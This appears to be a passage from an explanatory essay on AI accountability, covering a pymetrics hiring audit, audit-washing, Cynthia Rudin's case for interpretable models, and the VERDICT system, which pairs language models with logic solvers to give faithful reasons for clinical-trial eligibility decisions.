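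| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio of lower rate to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

This does not prove that the audit was wrong. The auditors checked the test that pymetrics ran on people already in its database before it released a model. Applicants for a particular job may differ from those people, and the auditors had not looked at the firm's yearly checks on models in use. Also, only about 40% of applicants had reported their race. But an employer who took "passed" to mean that the screening would not discriminate in practice would have been relying on something nobody had audited.

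### Audits for show

Kun presents the pymetrics audit as a good example of accountable AI, but two of the three powers in Kun's own definition were weak or missing. The only sanction was publication of the results, and Kun's diagram of the process omits the stage where the forum and the actor discuss the account.

Kun also cites a review of AI audits by Birhane and colleagues (2024), who warn that powerful organisations can use audits to look accountable without being so, known as audit-washing. They therefore want auditors to explain why they are assessing a system and what should happen as a result, as well as how they measured it. They found that audits outside universities often have consequences. For instance, Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

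An audit also depends on a standard set by someone else. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that algorithms will not reliably make hiring fairer without meaningful standards. The standard used to audit pymetrics, the four-fifths rule, may not last. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain it. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, though other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

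Six of the largest AI developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the White House (Reuters, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor"). How useful the audits are will depend on who sets their scope, whether anyone outside the company can read the results, and what happens to a company that fails.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to use an opaque model for important decisions and then look for ways to check it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always agreed with the network, a bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and would not need the network. If it agrees in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision the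 network did not make, and has no way to tell.

One of Rudin's examples is a rule for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program used to score Eric Loomis. A defendant can see at once which part of the rule applied to him, and can object that it counts his sex against him. Because the rule is the entire process that produces the prediction, stating the rule describes that process accurately.

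The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. A bank that decides 100,000 applications a year would get another 1,000 wrong for each percentage point of accuracy it gave up. Rudin replies that simple models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income and missed payments. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple, but developers rarely look for it. Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for some high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs as well.

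This argument is persuasive for a scorecard but less so for photographs or free text, where nobody has found a short rule about pixels or words that works as well as a large network. Rudin points to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples. The explanation might then be "its head looks like this one". A person can check whether the two heads look alike, but the network's weights still determine what counts as alike.

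An interpretable model can still be a bad one. The auditors of the pymetrics models described them as interpretable, but the models for some positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

### A system that has to produce its reasons

Many decisions require someone to apply written rules to a messy file. A language model can read the file, but its stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system in which a language model reads the file but does not make the decision. Its designers tested it on clinical trials, where a doctor needs to know whether a patient qualifies.

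They define an accountable decision-maker as a function that takes a set of requirements *y*, a case *x* and a set of policies *Π* for handling missing information, and returns four things:

DECIDE(*y*, *x*, *Π*) = (*d*, *γ*, *ρ*, *δ*)

Here *d* is the decision and *γ* is a trace of the logical steps that led to it. The assumptions *ρ* are values that neither the case nor the policies establish. The pivotal conditions *δ* are those that would reverse the decision if they changed. The definition comes with a test, which the designers call self-faithfulness. If someone changes the pivotal conditions and runs the system again, the decision must change.

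This is narrower than accountability as Bovens defines it, because it includes no forum and no consequences. It describes what an actor would need to have ready when a forum asks.

VERDICT divides the work as follows:

1. A language model breaks the trial's written requirements into the smallest conditions that can be checked separately, and joins them in a logical formula.
2. A language model searches the patient's record for each condition. It marks the value as observed if the record settles it, as imputed if a policy supplies it, and as unresolved otherwise.
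3. A logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, tests the formula against these values. If they can, the patient is eligible.
4. A related solver finds the smallest number of values that would have to change to reverse the result.
5. A language model puts the solvers' output into ordinary prose.

The bank could use the same design. Suppose the bank requires a margin of at least 25, no recent bankruptcy and a permanent job. The applicant's file lists an income of 40 and debts of 20 but has no information about bankruptcy or the type of job. The bank's policy is to presume there was no bankruptcy if the file doesn't list one, but it has no policy for missing information about jobs.

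| Output | What the applicant would get |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused |
| Trace | 40 − 20 = 20, which is less than 25 |
| Assumption | The job is permanent |
| Pivotal condition | A change in income or debts that brings the margin to 25 |

The solver gives each unresolved condition the value that favours the applicant, and lists these conditions so that somebody can check them. An applicant with a temporary job would learn from this letter that paying off 5 of debt might not be enough. A counterfactual explanation that covered only income would have left that out.

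VERDICT did not lose accuracy by giving an account of its decisions, at least in two tests. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best system that let GPT-4.1 decide by itself. That margin is small, and a panel of language models supplied the correct answers, with a doctor checking a sample. On 363 other pairs, which people had judged, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 73% for an earlier combination of language model and solver.

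The differences in consistency were larger. When the researchers gave language models the policies for missing information, the models made the required decision in only about two thirds of cases. With the most help, they reached 71% to 81%. The researchers also edited patients' records to remove the reasons a language model had given for a rejection, then ran it again. Depending on the system, it changed its answer in only 27% to 65% of cases. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the edits found about a fifth of them faulty, so the true rates may differ somewhat.

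In principle, VERDICT always passes both tests, because the solver calculates the decision and the pivotal conditions from the same formula. That guarantee covers the language model's encoding of the case, not the patient's record itself. The patient records were also synthetic, and were shorter and tidier than real hospital records. A clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of two other systems, but the comparison with each system covered only 16 cases.

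Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, use a similar combination to check decisions made by others. Their system translates California's food-assistance rules into logic and tests whether the reasons in an official notice satisfy them. If they do not, the solver identifies the conflicting provisions. The researchers tested the system on notices from 50 appeals and report that it detected legal defects in explanations that looked reasonable. An applicant could use it without access to the agency's software. But a notice can be legally sound and still give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

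### What happens when the network reads the file

VERDICT's trace begins after the language model has finished reading. If the model records an income of 40, the trace shows everything that followed from that figure, but not how the model arrived at it. The neural network is as opaque as before, but it now handles less of the process.

For many facts, the lack of an explanation for the network's strategy hardly matters. VERDICT links each condition to the requirement it came from, and each observed value to the evidence in the record. If the payslip shows 45 and the network read a different number, the applicant can point to the payslip, and nobody needs to know why the network misread it. The researchers traced 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official answers, and only ten came from misread text. In another 31, the system had filled in missing information differently from the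 people who wrote the answers. Those 31 are disagreements about policy, which a bank and a regulator could argue about openly.

An explanation of the network's strategy matters more when reading a document requires judgement. Suppose the bank lends only to people in "stable employment", and the file contains a letter from an employer who has hired the applicant on a series of one-year contracts. The network must classify this employment as stable or not, and the solver will treat its answer as a fact. The letter supports either answer, so checking it cannot show why the network chose one over the other. If the network tends to be stricter when the applicant has a foreign surname, the trace will still be logically valid in every case. The bank could reduce the risk by replacing "stable" with something easier to check, such as two years with the same employer. A person would then have chosen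 that part of the strategy and could be asked to defend it.

The Danish public sector already makes wide use of software built on such choices. In *Accountable Software Systems* (Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues), Thomas Hildebrandt describes tools that let legal experts turn a law into explicit rules and test them in simulations before officials use them. But somebody must be able to write the rule down, as is possible with a housing benefit law that sets out who qualifies. Banks use neural networks to predict which borrowers will default because the networks can find patterns that nobody knew how to write down. A solver could apply such a pattern consistently only after somebody had turned it into a rule.
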